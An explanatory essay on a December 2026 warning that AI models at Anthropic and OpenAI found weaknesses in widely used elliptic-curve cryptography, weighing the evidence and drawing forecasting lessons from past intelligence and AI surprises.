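Public-key cryptography lets a browser and a bank's website agree on a secret even when strangers may be listening. The bank has a public key, which anyone can see, and a private key, which it never reveals. Someone who worked out the private key from the public one could impersonate the bank, but doing so requires solving a mathematical problem that should take far too long to be practical.

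RSA, the oldest widely used system, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers whose product is a given very large number. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies instead on how hard it is to work out how many steps lead from one point on a curve to another. Its keys are much shorter, most commonly 256 bits.

A large quantum computer could solve both problems. NIST, the US standards body, has therefore published post-quantum standards, which run on ordinary computers but rely on different mathematics, mainly involving grids of points called lattices. Governments and companies were already planning to switch to them over several years.

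### From rumour to joint statement

Rumours had been building for two weeks, including false claims that AI had broken RSA. On Monday 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, one of which described a quantum attack on the new post-quantum standards. The attack would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe, according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026). For two days, the rumours seemed to have been exaggerations of this result.

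On Wednesday 2 December, the NSA, the White House cyber office and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA announced that American AI companies had disclosed other discoveries, which affected some cryptography in use. The three agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". But in a separate notice to operators of classified and military networks, the NSA wrote that the discoveries and the prospect of quantum computers together posed a "significant threat". It urged them to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography at once. Eight large technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, endorsed the government's advice that day.

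Both descriptions of the threat could be accurate. An attack that costs $100 million per key is not widespread, but a rival state might pay that much to read important messages. The NSA also warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to read later, so a weakness that nobody can exploit until 2030 may still endanger a message sent today.

Britain confirmed the discovery on Thursday, when Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that it was new, valid and separate from Anthropic's lattice papers. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had learned of it from the United States through classified channels. Britain was therefore not an independent source, though its own experts may well have checked the discovery before Whitehouse called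 it valid.

The Financial Times reported the same day that unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic were behind the warning, and the companies confirmed this on Saturday (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). It also reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a version of RSA common in online finance. This conflicted with advice from Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare. Prince said Cloudflare had received a briefing, and he told people to assume that the problem affected both RSA and elliptic curves, according to the privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026). Prince may have been recommending caution more than describing what he had heard.

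Constantin (2026) reports in *Prince* that Bitcoin, whose owners approve payments with 256-bit elliptic-curve keys, fell to a two-year low. Cybersecurity shares rose sharply. But most traders were reading the same vague statements as everyone else, so the prices reflect how worried people were and provide little evidence about the mathematics.

On Saturday 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI published their joint statement, which said that the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. The companies had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop similar attacks. A US official told Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), "The world is not ending," which is also the title of their paper.

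| Question | Disclosed by 5 December | Withheld | What outsiders may infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is weak? | Some cryptography in current use, but not the post-quantum standards | The names of the algorithms | Probably 256-bit elliptic curves |
| How does the attack work? | It exploits the underlying mathematics | The methods | It probably runs on ordinary computers |
| When did the companies find it? | "In recent months", separately | The exact dates | Probably in the second half of 2026 |
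| How dangerous is it? | No immediate threat to the public | The cost of an attack | Probably too expensive for criminals |
| Who knows the details? | The companies and the US government | A full list of people briefed | More companies and allied governments know at least part of it |

### Working out which algorithm

The best public clue to the algorithm was a list in the NSA's guidance of unapproved methods that operators should look for. It included elliptic curves other than the large curves P-384 and P-521, so it covered P-256, the 256-bit curve that many websites use. RSA was not on the list, and the agency accepted both RSA and P-384 as temporary substitutes. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda concluded that 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought.

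However, the NSA had removed P-256 from its approved list about ten years earlier. *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) reports that the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi therefore considered its absence weak evidence of a new break. *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) adds that the agency usually recommends only one algorithm of each type, so it may leave out a secure one. If the NSA would have published the same list without a new break, the list is not evidence of one.

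Stronger evidence came on 3 December, when Google announced that from 15 March 2027 its Chrome browser would stop trusting P-256 keys belonging to certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites' identities. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) allowed those authorities to switch to other kinds of key, such as RSA or P-384. A general campaign for post-quantum cryptography would give Google no obvious reason to single out P-256, although it may have drawn the same conclusion as Valsorda from the NSA's list.

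The claim that the attack runs on ordinary computers is less certain. Eamonn Postlethwaite, a cryptographer at King's College London, listed three possible explanations in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies*. Someone might have found a new attack for ordinary computers, a more efficient attack for quantum computers, or a better way for quantum computers to correct their errors. When he wrote on 3 December, no public evidence favoured one explanation over another.

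Two days later, the companies said the weakness was in the mathematics of the cryptography, which makes better error correction an unlikely explanation. Valsorda had already argued against a quantum attack as the explanation, because such an attack would not be a significant threat without much better quantum computers, and the NSA had mentioned no progress in building them.

### What people did about it

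Officials would probably say there was no immediate threat whether the weakness was mild or fairly serious, because they would want to prevent panic either way. Their reassurance is therefore weak evidence of how serious the weakness was. Actions that take money and effort are usually better evidence, since an organisation rarely spends either on a problem it doesn't believe in.

Of the two companies' actions that required significant resources, the most informative was bringing forward the migration of their own systems. They had planned to finish several years from now, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027 and to migrate critical systems earlier. This will take many engineers away from other work.

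Google's decision will also create work, mostly for other people. About one in four unexpired web certificates depends on a P-256 authority, according to *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (Hurst, 2026). Nearly all of these certificates will expire before March anyway, so few website owners will have to do anything unusual. But the authorities had only 102 days' notice to prepare replacements.

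OpenAI apparently gave up some research as well. int08h quotes a report in The Information that Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, told staff to stop using its AI on problems that might break cryptography, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet". Claessens (2026), in *L'IA menace-t-elle nos systèmes de chiffrement ?*, a French summary of the Financial Times report, writes that both companies were asked to suspend such research. A company proving famous theorems every few weeks loses something by avoiding these problems. But Chen's instruction shows concern about what the models might find next, so it would make sense even if the existing weakness were mild.

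The NSA had long discouraged hybrid systems, which combine an older method with a post-quantum one, but it went against its own advice and allowed a hybrid that uses a 256-bit curve. Valsorda thinks it did so because that hybrid is the most widely available option and the agency is in a hurry.

Britain, by contrast, kept its timetable, which gives organisations until the end of 2030 to move their highest-priority systems. Whitehouse said he didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. A deadline four years away would be hard to defend if he had learned of an attack on common keys that required few resources. Britain may also have had less need to change its timetable because post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic.

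### A serious break, a modest weakness or a push to migrate

There are three main ways to read the warning. The companies may have found a serious break, which here means that a well-funded attacker could work out an ordinary 256-bit key for less than $1 million. They may have found a weakness that is too expensive to exploit now but could get worse. Or officials may have used a minor discovery to speed up a migration they already wanted.

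The early migration helps to rule out the last of these but does little to distinguish between the other two. The table uses invented starting beliefs to show how a forecaster might take this evidence into account.

| Reading | Probability before | Chance that the companies would migrate this early | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious break | 10% | 90% | 21% |
| Modest weakness | 50% | 60% | 70% |
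| Push to migrate | 40% | 10% | 9% |

The forecaster multiplies the first two numbers in each row, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The probability of a push to migrate falls from 40% to 9%. A modest weakness was five times as likely as a serious break and is still more than three times as likely, because a company would want to hurry in either case.

**The case for a serious break** rests mainly on the warning's urgency. In *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto), the cryptographer Edoardo Persichetti called an NSA warning of this kind "quite rare". On 3 December, experts told Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. But the companies were withholding their methods, so outsiders would have had no such evidence even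 if AI had cracked it.

The details of the response are harder to explain if the break is serious. Google gave authorities more than three months and, for now, still accepts websites' own P-256 keys. The NSA recommended P-384, a larger curve of the same general type, which it probably would not have done if it feared the attack would soon reach larger keys.

**A modest weakness** fits these details better, and also fits the most specific rumour. Cook (2026), in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, had heard speculation about a new algorithm that reduces the security of a 256-bit curve from 128 bits to about 85. Each bit doubles the work of an attack, so the algorithm would make one trillions of times easier. Cook estimates that the energy to break one key would still cost about $100 million, with a range of $10 million to $1 billion. Under the same rumour, P-384 would keep 128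 bits of security, which would explain why the NSA considers it good enough for now.

A weakness of this size could quickly become dangerous. Losing another ten bits of security would make an attack about a thousand times cheaper, cutting Cook's $100 million to roughly $100,000. According to Soghoian, Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, called the migration a strategic priority and not a tactical emergency.

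The companies' deadline also fits this reading. Open models seem to match the best private ones after about six to ten and a half months. If the companies made their discovery in September 2026, which is only a guess, an open model might be able to repeat it between March and mid-July 2027, around when the companies expect to finish migrating. They also pointed out that "American labs are not the only research labs".

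**The push to migrate** best explains some of the timing. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for US national security systems must use post-quantum algorithms, as Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. The NSA published its notice 30 days before that date. Google had already recommended in March that migration be finished by 2029, and President Trump had ordered a faster migration in June, according to Sabin (2026) in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*. Whitehouse used the discovery to tell British organisations that their deadlines "aren't optional".

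But officials can use a real discovery to promote a policy they already supported. Two competing companies have said they found the weaknesses, and Britain has called the discovery valid. The existing plans can therefore explain the warning's tone and timing, but not all of its content. A forecaster could reasonably put about 85% on a modest weakness and most of the rest on a serious break.

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, came to a similar view in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026). The warning surprised him at first, because people have studied the post-quantum algorithms less than the old ones, so AI might be expected to find more flaws in them. The NSA's list persuaded him that the problem was with elliptic curves. A source he trusted then told him that P-256 was broken. Schneier stressed that cryptographers call an algorithm broken when it is weaker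 than expected, even if nobody can use the flaw against a working system. He thought the panic was unjustified but the warning "real and important".

In *What the NSA’s Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means*, Adam Segal, who directs cyber policy research at the Council on Foreign Relations, relied more on what the agencies had written. He noted that many people concluded that current encryption was unsafe even though the agencies had explicitly denied an immediate and widespread threat. He thought the message was that AI had shortened the time available for a migration that many organisations were putting off because it was expensive and the danger seemed abstract. Segal was right that the public overreacted, but anyone who read only the official wording would have missed the evidence about elliptic curves.

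### Two older cryptographic secrets

Governments have kept cryptographic discoveries secret for much longer than this. In 1970 James Ellis, who worked for the British intelligence agency GCHQ, showed that public-key cryptography was possible. His colleague Clifford Cocks devised a system much like RSA in 1973. American academics published the general idea in 1976 and RSA in 1977, without knowing about the British work. GCHQ kept its work secret until 1997.

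The other case is differential cryptanalysis, which attacks a cipher by studying how small changes to a message alter the encrypted result. A team at IBM found it by 1974 while designing the cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard, and learned that the NSA already knew about it. They made the cipher resistant to the attack but kept their reasons secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered the technique and published it around 1990. Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, published a full account in 1994.

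| Discovery | First known to exist | Method became public | Public learned who had it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key cryptography | 1970, GCHQ | 1976, after 6 years | 1997, after 27 years |
| System much like RSA | 1973, GCHQ | 1977, after 4 years | 1997, after 24 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974, IBM and the NSA | About 1990, after 16 years | 1994, after 20 years |
| Weaknesses found with AI | "Recent months" of 2026 | Not yet public | December 2026, within months |

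In the older cases, the public had the method years before it knew who had discovered it first, but in 2026 it learned who had made the discovery while the method was still secret. The companies had a reason to speak that GCHQ lacked, because millions of organisations needed to replace their cryptography and would not do so without a warning.

Rediscovery also seems to be faster. Outsiders took 4 to 16 years to repeat the older discoveries, while Anthropic and OpenAI separately found their cryptographic weaknesses, probably within a few months of each other. Their models may have been similar enough to make this less of a coincidence than it looks. Schneier expects OpenAI's halt on cryptographic research to help for only a few months, until open models catch up.

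The older cases also bear on whether the NSA already knew about the new weaknesses. In *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Wang, 2026), Andy Wang suspects that the agency knew of an attack on 256-bit curves that took a lot of computing power, and kept it for spying. In 2015 the NSA dropped P-256 from its approved list and told suppliers who had not yet adopted elliptic curves not to spend much money on them. It cited progress in quantum computing, but it also put RSA back on the list, which a quantum computer would also break.

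An eleven-year secret would be shorter than the one about differential cryptanalysis, and the NSA has an obvious interest in attacks that others don't know about. But Whitehouse described the discovery as new, and as Soghoian points out, only people with access to classified information can say what the agency knew. The history of the Data Encryption Standard also shows the danger of reading too much into unexplained official choices. For years, many outsiders suspected that the NSA had planted a weakness in the parts of the cipher whose design IBM would not explain. The NSA did favour a short key, which made the cipher easier to break, but the unexplained parts were designed to make it stronger.

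## How forecasts moved after earlier surprises

We won't know for years how well forecasters judged the cryptography warning. But we already know how several older surprises turned out, so we can compare the forecasts people made before each one with the forecasts that replaced them. Some forecasters revised their forecasts too little, correcting the date or number that had been wrong but keeping the reasoning behind it. Others revised too much, assuming that a rival who had hidden one thing must be hiding many more.

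| Surprise | Forecast beforehand | Revision | How it fared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic bomb, 1949 | Most probably mid-1953 | New estimates of the atomic programme | Held up for the second bomb, but the hydrogen bomb was another surprise |
| Iraq's nuclear programme, 1991 | No weapon until the late 1990s | Analysts came to assume that Iraq was hiding more | In 2002 they described a revived programme that didn't exist |
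| AI scores on a mathematics test, 2022 | 12.7% | Higher forecasts | Still too low |
| DeepSeek, January 2025 | Strong demand for Nvidia's chips | Nvidia lost $600 billion in a day | Its shares more than recovered within a year |
| AI mathematics, 2026 | Patel: superintelligence the better part of a decade away or more | Patel: by 2030 | Too early to tell |

### The Soviet atomic bomb

In October 1946, American intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviet Union would build an atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953. They returned to the question regularly, but their estimates became less accurate. By July 1948 the CIA considered mid-1953 the most probable date, and it repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested a bomb (Steury 2005, *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*).

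The CIA's 1948 *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* had also given mid-1950 as the earliest date by which a bomb was "remotely possible". The first Soviet test came almost four years before the analysts' best guess and most of a year before their earliest date.

The analysts' reasoning relied heavily on uranium supply. Prewar geological surveys showed little high-grade ore in the Soviet Union, and Western governments were restricting exports of the equipment needed to process it, so the analysts concluded that shortages would hold the programme back. But by 1946 the Soviets were already mining usable deposits in the Urals. The analysts had too much confidence in the old surveys, and Steury doesn't blame Soviet deception for the mistake.

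They also had evidence pointing the other way. In January 1947, reports from a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, showed that it was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. American production was 3–5 tons a year. Only a nuclear programme could need so much calcium of that purity, and each month's shipment was enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal. A CIA report that June acknowledged that the calcium pointed to two large reactors, but it gave more weight to the estimated ore reserves, which were too small to supply them.

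The same report used American experience to estimate the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb. It assumed that in June 1947 the Soviets had at best a small test reactor, like the one the United States first ran in December 1942. The first American bomb test came 31 months after that reactor started, so the report's earliest date was January 1950. Steury thinks the American timetable was a poor guide, because the Soviets had help from spies and German scientists and knew for certain that a bomb could work. But the starting date was probably the bigger problem. The first Soviet reactor had been running since December 1946, and the bomb test followed 32 months later, so with the right starting date the American timetable would have been off by only a month.

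The CIA learned from the first Soviet atomic test. By October 1949, its *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (1949) credited the result to the top priority Moscow had given the programme. When the Soviets tested a second bomb in 1951, the agency's *Soviet Atomic Energy Estimate* (1951) reported that the government's atomic intelligence committee saw "no reason for revising" its July figures.

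The correction was narrow, however. In July 1950 the CIA still believed that the Soviets had gained nothing from spying on the American bomb project, although Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on it, had confessed in January to passing them its secrets. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear weapon, nine months after the first American test. The timing shocked the United States again, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. The Soviet device was much less powerful than the American one, but after Soviet scientists beat American estimates by years in 1949, forecasters should have seen a fair chance of an early Soviet hydrogen bomb.

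### Iraq after 1991

In November 1990, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq probably wouldn't have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a formal, coordinated programme. After the Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had been running a large nuclear weapons programme and had explored several ways of enriching uranium. According to the 2005 *Case Study* by the WMD Commission, a presidential panel led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, this discovery strongly influenced assessments throughout the 1990s and afterwards.

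At first the agencies revised their forecasts sensibly. They estimated that Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough material for a bomb once it restarted work, and as late as December 2000 they saw no sign that it had taken major steps. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) considers the nuclear assessments from before 2002 generally accurate. The shock of 1991 therefore can't explain the later failure by itself. But analysts already found it hard to interpret a lack of evidence. In 1997, six years after the war, they said they couldn't be sure whether the five to seven years had begun.

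In March 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which had the government's main nuclear experts, thought they were more likely for rockets. They had the same dimensions and material as the tubes in rockets Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. In 2002, analysts worried they might "again be facing a surprise similar to the one in 1991".

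That October, most agencies concluded with moderate confidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade. Even the Department of Energy agreed that the programme had restarted, though it relied on other evidence. Only the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991 and had most likely wanted the tubes for rockets.

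In *Why Intelligence Fails*, the political scientist Jervis (2011) attributes part of the failure to "overlearning". People who have been badly wrong take care not to repeat the mistake and are then likely to make the opposite one. He argues that the agencies treated Iraqi deception as a fact instead of a hypothesis to test. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a probable cover story. After UN inspectors had searched for years without finding biological weapons facilities, the CIA wrote in a memo that this showed the facilities were "well hidden".

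The analysts in effect assumed that a search would fail whether or not the weapons existed, so no number of failed searches could change their minds. Suppose instead that each search had a 30% chance of finding the weapons if they existed. Someone who started out 80% sure the weapons existed should have been only about 40% sure after five independent failures.

Jervis doubts that better reasoning would have led the agencies to the right answer. Iraq kept obstructing inspectors even when this made an invasion almost certain, and Jervis thinks the true explanation fitted the available evidence no better than the false one. Even intelligence services in countries that opposed the war believed Iraq had active weapons programmes. But the agencies could have admitted how little evidence they had and how much they relied on the assumption that Iraq was hiding the rest.

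A forecaster could make the same mistake after the cryptography announcement by assuming that AI companies must have equally dramatic secrets in biology, then dismissing every denial as what a secretive company would say. If forecasters can't describe any evidence that would lower their estimate, they are no longer testing it.

### Benchmark contests

The Soviet Union and Iraq were hiding their work, but progress in AI has often surprised people even when nobody was hiding it, as with ChatGPT. In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt organised a contest in which forecasters predicted future AI scores on public benchmarks. One of these, MATH, consists of problems from school mathematics competitions. The best model at the time solved 6.9% of them. The forecasters expected 12.7% by the end of June 2022 and 52% by June 2025, and Steinhardt found even the 2025 forecast surprisingly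 high. At the end of June 2022, Google published a model that scored 50.3%, about three years ahead of the forecast.

Secrecy can't explain such a large error, because the model probably didn't exist when the forecasters made their predictions, though Google presumably knew the score shortly before publishing it. Google took a general language model, trained it further on scientific papers and mathematical web pages, and had it write out its reasoning. The model tried each problem many times, and Google used the most common answer. Researchers had already discussed most of these techniques in public, but the forecasters underestimated how quickly someone would combine them successfully.

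Although the forecasters underestimated progress on MATH, progress was slower than they expected on a test of how well image-recognition models resist deliberate tampering. The MATH result was therefore a reason to expect faster progress in mathematics, and perhaps in other kinds of reasoning, but not to raise every AI forecast by the same amount.

Later forecasters could have learned from this but still underestimated progress. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament between June and October 2022 in which superforecasters, people with unusually good prediction records, gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Experts gave it 8.6%. It happened in July 2025. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes a wider pattern in which AI capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect.

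If a forecast of published scores can be wrong by this much, a surprise is only weak evidence of secrecy. A forecaster who underestimated the speed of AI progress but blames secrecy for the error will look for hidden models and may keep underestimating the public ones.

### DeepSeek

In late December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a language model that anyone could download. According to its technical report, the final training run cost about $5.6 million, far less than people thought the leading American companies were spending. Most investors took no notice. Understanding AI's *I don't believe DeepSeek crashed Nvidia's stock* notes that V3 didn't seem very different from the open models that Meta, Mistral and others had released.

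On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a version of V3 trained to work through problems at length. A week later Nvidia lost about $600 billion of its market value in a day, as McKenna (2025) reported in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*. The training cost had been public for a month by then. In *AI incumbents wrestle with their DeepSeek hangovers*, Bicheno (2025) found the timing odd because the news behind the fall had been public for a week.

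R1 did provide new information. It competed with OpenAI's o1 only about four months after o1's first public release, so a Chinese company was closer to the leading American one than many people had assumed. DeepSeek also showed users the model's reasoning, which OpenAI kept hidden, and published a detailed account of how it trained the model. An investor following closely should have changed their view of training costs in December and of the American lead on 20 January.

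Little about the technology was new by 27 January, but many more people had heard of DeepSeek, partly because its app had reached the top of Apple's download chart. Dating the breakthrough by the market's reaction would put R1 a week late and the cheap training behind it a month late.

The most common explanation for the fall in Nvidia's shares is that investors expected cheaper training to reduce demand for its chips, although Understanding AI doubts that DeepSeek was the cause. If investors did expect this, their forecast was poor. Nvidia's shares rose 58% over the year after the fall, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Since they had lost about 17% on the day, this left them roughly 31% above their price before the fall. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the market's response a "massive overreaction".

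Share prices are an imperfect test because they depend on many other things. But DeepSeek released seven more model updates over the following months without causing a similar reaction among investors, according to a CNBC report carried by Vietnam Star. Investors had by then accepted that a Chinese company could build strong models cheaply, so they learned less from another one.

### Patel and Erdil after the mathematics results

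In 2026, AI's results in mathematics led some people to change their forecasts for AI research. Earlier in the year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, he predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

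Patel had long argued that models are hard to use for ordinary work because they don't learn on the job as people do. He still thinks so, as he explains in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), but he now thinks AI research may need on-the-job learning less than other work does.

Patel's argument starts from the speed of progress in mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later they were solving famous open problems by combining persistence with knowledge from many fields. Those problems had checkable answers, and Patel thinks much of AI research is similar. A company wants to know whether a new training method produces a better model, and it can use the method without understanding why it works.

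The philosopher Toby Ord objected that there was very little evidence AI could "ask powerful questions" or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved the famous problems without this ability, and that AI companies need it less than mathematicians do. He also cites direct evidence from AI research. Anthropic reported that Claude was leading more than 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, and METR found that AI use probably caused most of the company's recent speed-up.

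Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, knew about the same mathematics results and still thought full automation was as likely to come after 2040 as before it. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil said that the main disagreement was over a feedback loop known as a software-only singularity. In this loop, better AIs find ways to make more progress with the same chips and data, which leads to still better AIs, until a company makes perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too weak to justify much confidence, and he gives it a 10–20% chance over the next three years.

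The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan raises a related objection. He expects AI to speed up research only moderately, because people will still do the work that is hard to specify. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but he says they release software only moderately faster for the same reason. Testing a new training method may also take a lot of computing power, whereas a computer can usually check a proof with little. If so, having more ideas to test would help an AI company less than it helps a mathematician.

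Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. He has admitted to Epoch AI that his forecasts for mathematics in 2023 were too pessimistic. He could be making the CIA's mistake of correcting one forecast and leaving the others unchanged, but he has a specific reason to think that success in mathematics won't carry over to other areas.

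Patel's revision is better supported than the 2002 Iraq estimate because he has evidence from AI research as well as mathematics. His prediction that AI will soon match the best researchers seems reasonable. His prediction about every field by 2030 is harder to justify, since it depends on how far the feedback loop goes, and we can learn little about that from the mathematics results.

Forecasters also risk overreacting to AI's successes. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said in Patel's *Noam Brown* (2026) that "we never want" to underestimate AI again. That rule makes sense for safety testing, where underestimating a model can be dangerous, but a forecaster who followed it would have to overestimate AI much of the time. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, describes expert opinion swinging towards short timelines, then longer ones, then short ones again between late 2024 and early 2026, while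 AI improved fairly steadily.

The next few years will only partly settle the disagreement. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who debated him, puts the chance above 50%. If it happens, the evidence will favour Kokotajlo's view by a factor of at least 2.5, and if it doesn't, the evidence will favour Erdil's by at least 1.6. In the second case, someone who now finds the two views equally plausible should give Erdil's at least 62%. A test could come sooner, because Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027.

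## Discounting silence and updating on a revelation

A forecaster can avoid some of these mistakes by deciding how much each kind of news would matter before it arrives. They write down a starting probability for the claim and a likelihood ratio for each thing they might learn. The probabilities in these examples are illustrative, and a forecaster would need to replace them with estimates for a particular company or army.

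### How much silence counts

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that a company has a model with some valuable skill, and nobody outside the company has seen any sign of it. Imagine 1,000 companies in this position, of which 300 have such a model and 700 don't.

If 300 of 1,000 companies have the skill, and each of them had a 90% chance of showing it by now, then about 270 have shown it and 30 are silent. The 700 companies without the skill are silent too, so 30 of the 730 silent companies have it, or 4%. If the chance of showing it was only 20%, about 240 of the 300 are still silent, and 240 of the 940 silent companies have the skill. That is 26%, only slightly below the 30% forecast before accounting for silence.

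In general, if p is the starting probability and q is the chance that outsiders would have seen the capability by now, silence changes the estimate to:

p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

Outsiders see a capability only if its holder uses or announces it and someone notices. A government with a new hacking tool might be 80% likely to use it within a year, but if victims detect only 5% of such attacks, q is 0.8 × 0.05, or 0.04. A year of silence then lowers a 30% estimate that the tool exists to 29%. The size of q also depends on what the holder gains by waiting, so it should usually be high for a company with something to sell and low for a government saving a weapon for a crisis.

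Long silences are easy to overrate. Suppose that half of the 300 holders would each have a 50% chance of showing the skill in any given year, while the other half would save it for a war. After five peaceful years, about 5 of the first 150 and all 150 of the others are still silent. The estimate is therefore 155 out of the 855 still silent, or 18%, and another fifty peaceful years would hardly lower it. A forecaster who gave every holder the average chance of 25% a year would get 9% after five years and would wrongly keep lowering the estimate.

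Economists have studied how people interpret silence. Suppose five companies each have a different test score from 1 to 5, and each can publish its score or withhold it but can't lie. The company with a 5 publishes. Buyers then expect a silent company to have scored 2.5 on average, so the company with a 4 gains by publishing too, and the same reasoning applies to the companies with a 3 and a 2. Only the company with a 1 has nothing to gain by publishing, so buyers should assume that a silent company scored 1.

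*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this reasoning in a laboratory game where a sender had private information and chose whether to disclose it to a receiver. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. They withheld more when they expected the receiver not to infer bad news from their silence, and on average those expectations were accurate. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about undisclosed information unless they got repeated feedback.

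Forecasters of secret capabilities rarely get that feedback, because they may wait years to learn what a silence meant. They may therefore assume too high a score when a company that wants to look impressive leaves a standard test out of its launch announcement. The result doesn't apply to an army that wants to look weaker than it is, since the army may be keeping quiet about its strengths.

### Boasts and denials

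The same rule applies when the holder speaks. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that a drone maker's software can find targets by itself, and the maker then announces that it can. If the maker would make this claim 90% of the time whether or not it was true, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the forecast should stay at 30%. If the maker would make the claim 90% of the time when it was true and 60% of the time when it was false, the ratio is 1.5 and the forecast should rise to 39%.

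A claim is stronger evidence when a false one would hurt whoever made it. If the maker has agreed to an independent trial next month, it might make a false claim only 10% of the time. The ratio is then 9, and the forecast rises to 79%. Computer-checked proofs are an extreme case, because a company can hardly ever publish a false one without being caught.

A boast can leave a forecast lower than it started if no demonstration follows. Suppose the maker whose claim raised the estimate to 39% has not given a demonstration, and a maker with working software would have had a 70% chance of giving one by now. The formula for silence then lowers the forecast from 39% to 16%.

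Denials work the same way. If a company would deny having a dangerous model whether or not it had one, its denial should not change the forecast. American analysts misjudged Iraq's weapons programs partly because they treated denials and empty searches as evidence that weapons existed.

### What a revelation says about the rest

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that AI companies are hiding a great deal. The forecaster puts the chance of a dramatic revelation in any year at 80% if they are and 40% if they aren't. A revelation is twice as likely in the first case, so seeing one raises the forecaster's estimate from 30% to 46%.

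That forecaster must also lower the estimate after a year without a revelation. Such a year has a 20% chance if much is hidden and a 60% chance otherwise, so the ratio is one third and the estimate falls from 30% to 12.5%. Anyone who raises their estimate after a revelation but never lowers it after a quiet year is making a mistake, because they can expect it to rise whatever the truth is.

A revelation can justify a much larger revision than a quiet year does. Suppose someone puts the probability that much is hidden at 30%, and thinks a dramatic revelation has a 5% chance each year if much is hidden and a 0.5% chance otherwise. One revelation would raise the 30% to 81%, while a quiet year would lower it only to 29%. So someone can reasonably make little of the quiet years and then react strongly to the cryptography announcement, but only if they believe such an announcement would be very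 unlikely if companies were hiding little. That is hard to believe, because companies gain prestige from their discoveries and often announce them.

### Level and pace

A revelation can change a forecaster's estimate of how capable AI already was or of how fast it is improving, depending on when the developer achieved the capability. Suppose the best public score on some test has risen by one point a month, from 55 in June to 61 in December, when a company reveals that it has a model scoring 67.

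| What the forecaster learns | Best score in June | Best score now, in December | Forecast for next December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, before the revelation | 55 | 61 | 73 |
| The model already scored 67 in June | 67 | 73 | 85 |
| The score is new, and progress has doubled since June | 55 | 67 | 91 |
| The score is new, but came from a single lucky jump | 55 | 67 | 79 |

If the model is old, the company was 12 points ahead in June. The simplest assumption is that it has kept the same lead, so every estimate moves up by 12 points and the pace stays at one point a month. An old capability also suggests that the company may have something better by now, which is why the second row has the highest estimate for December.

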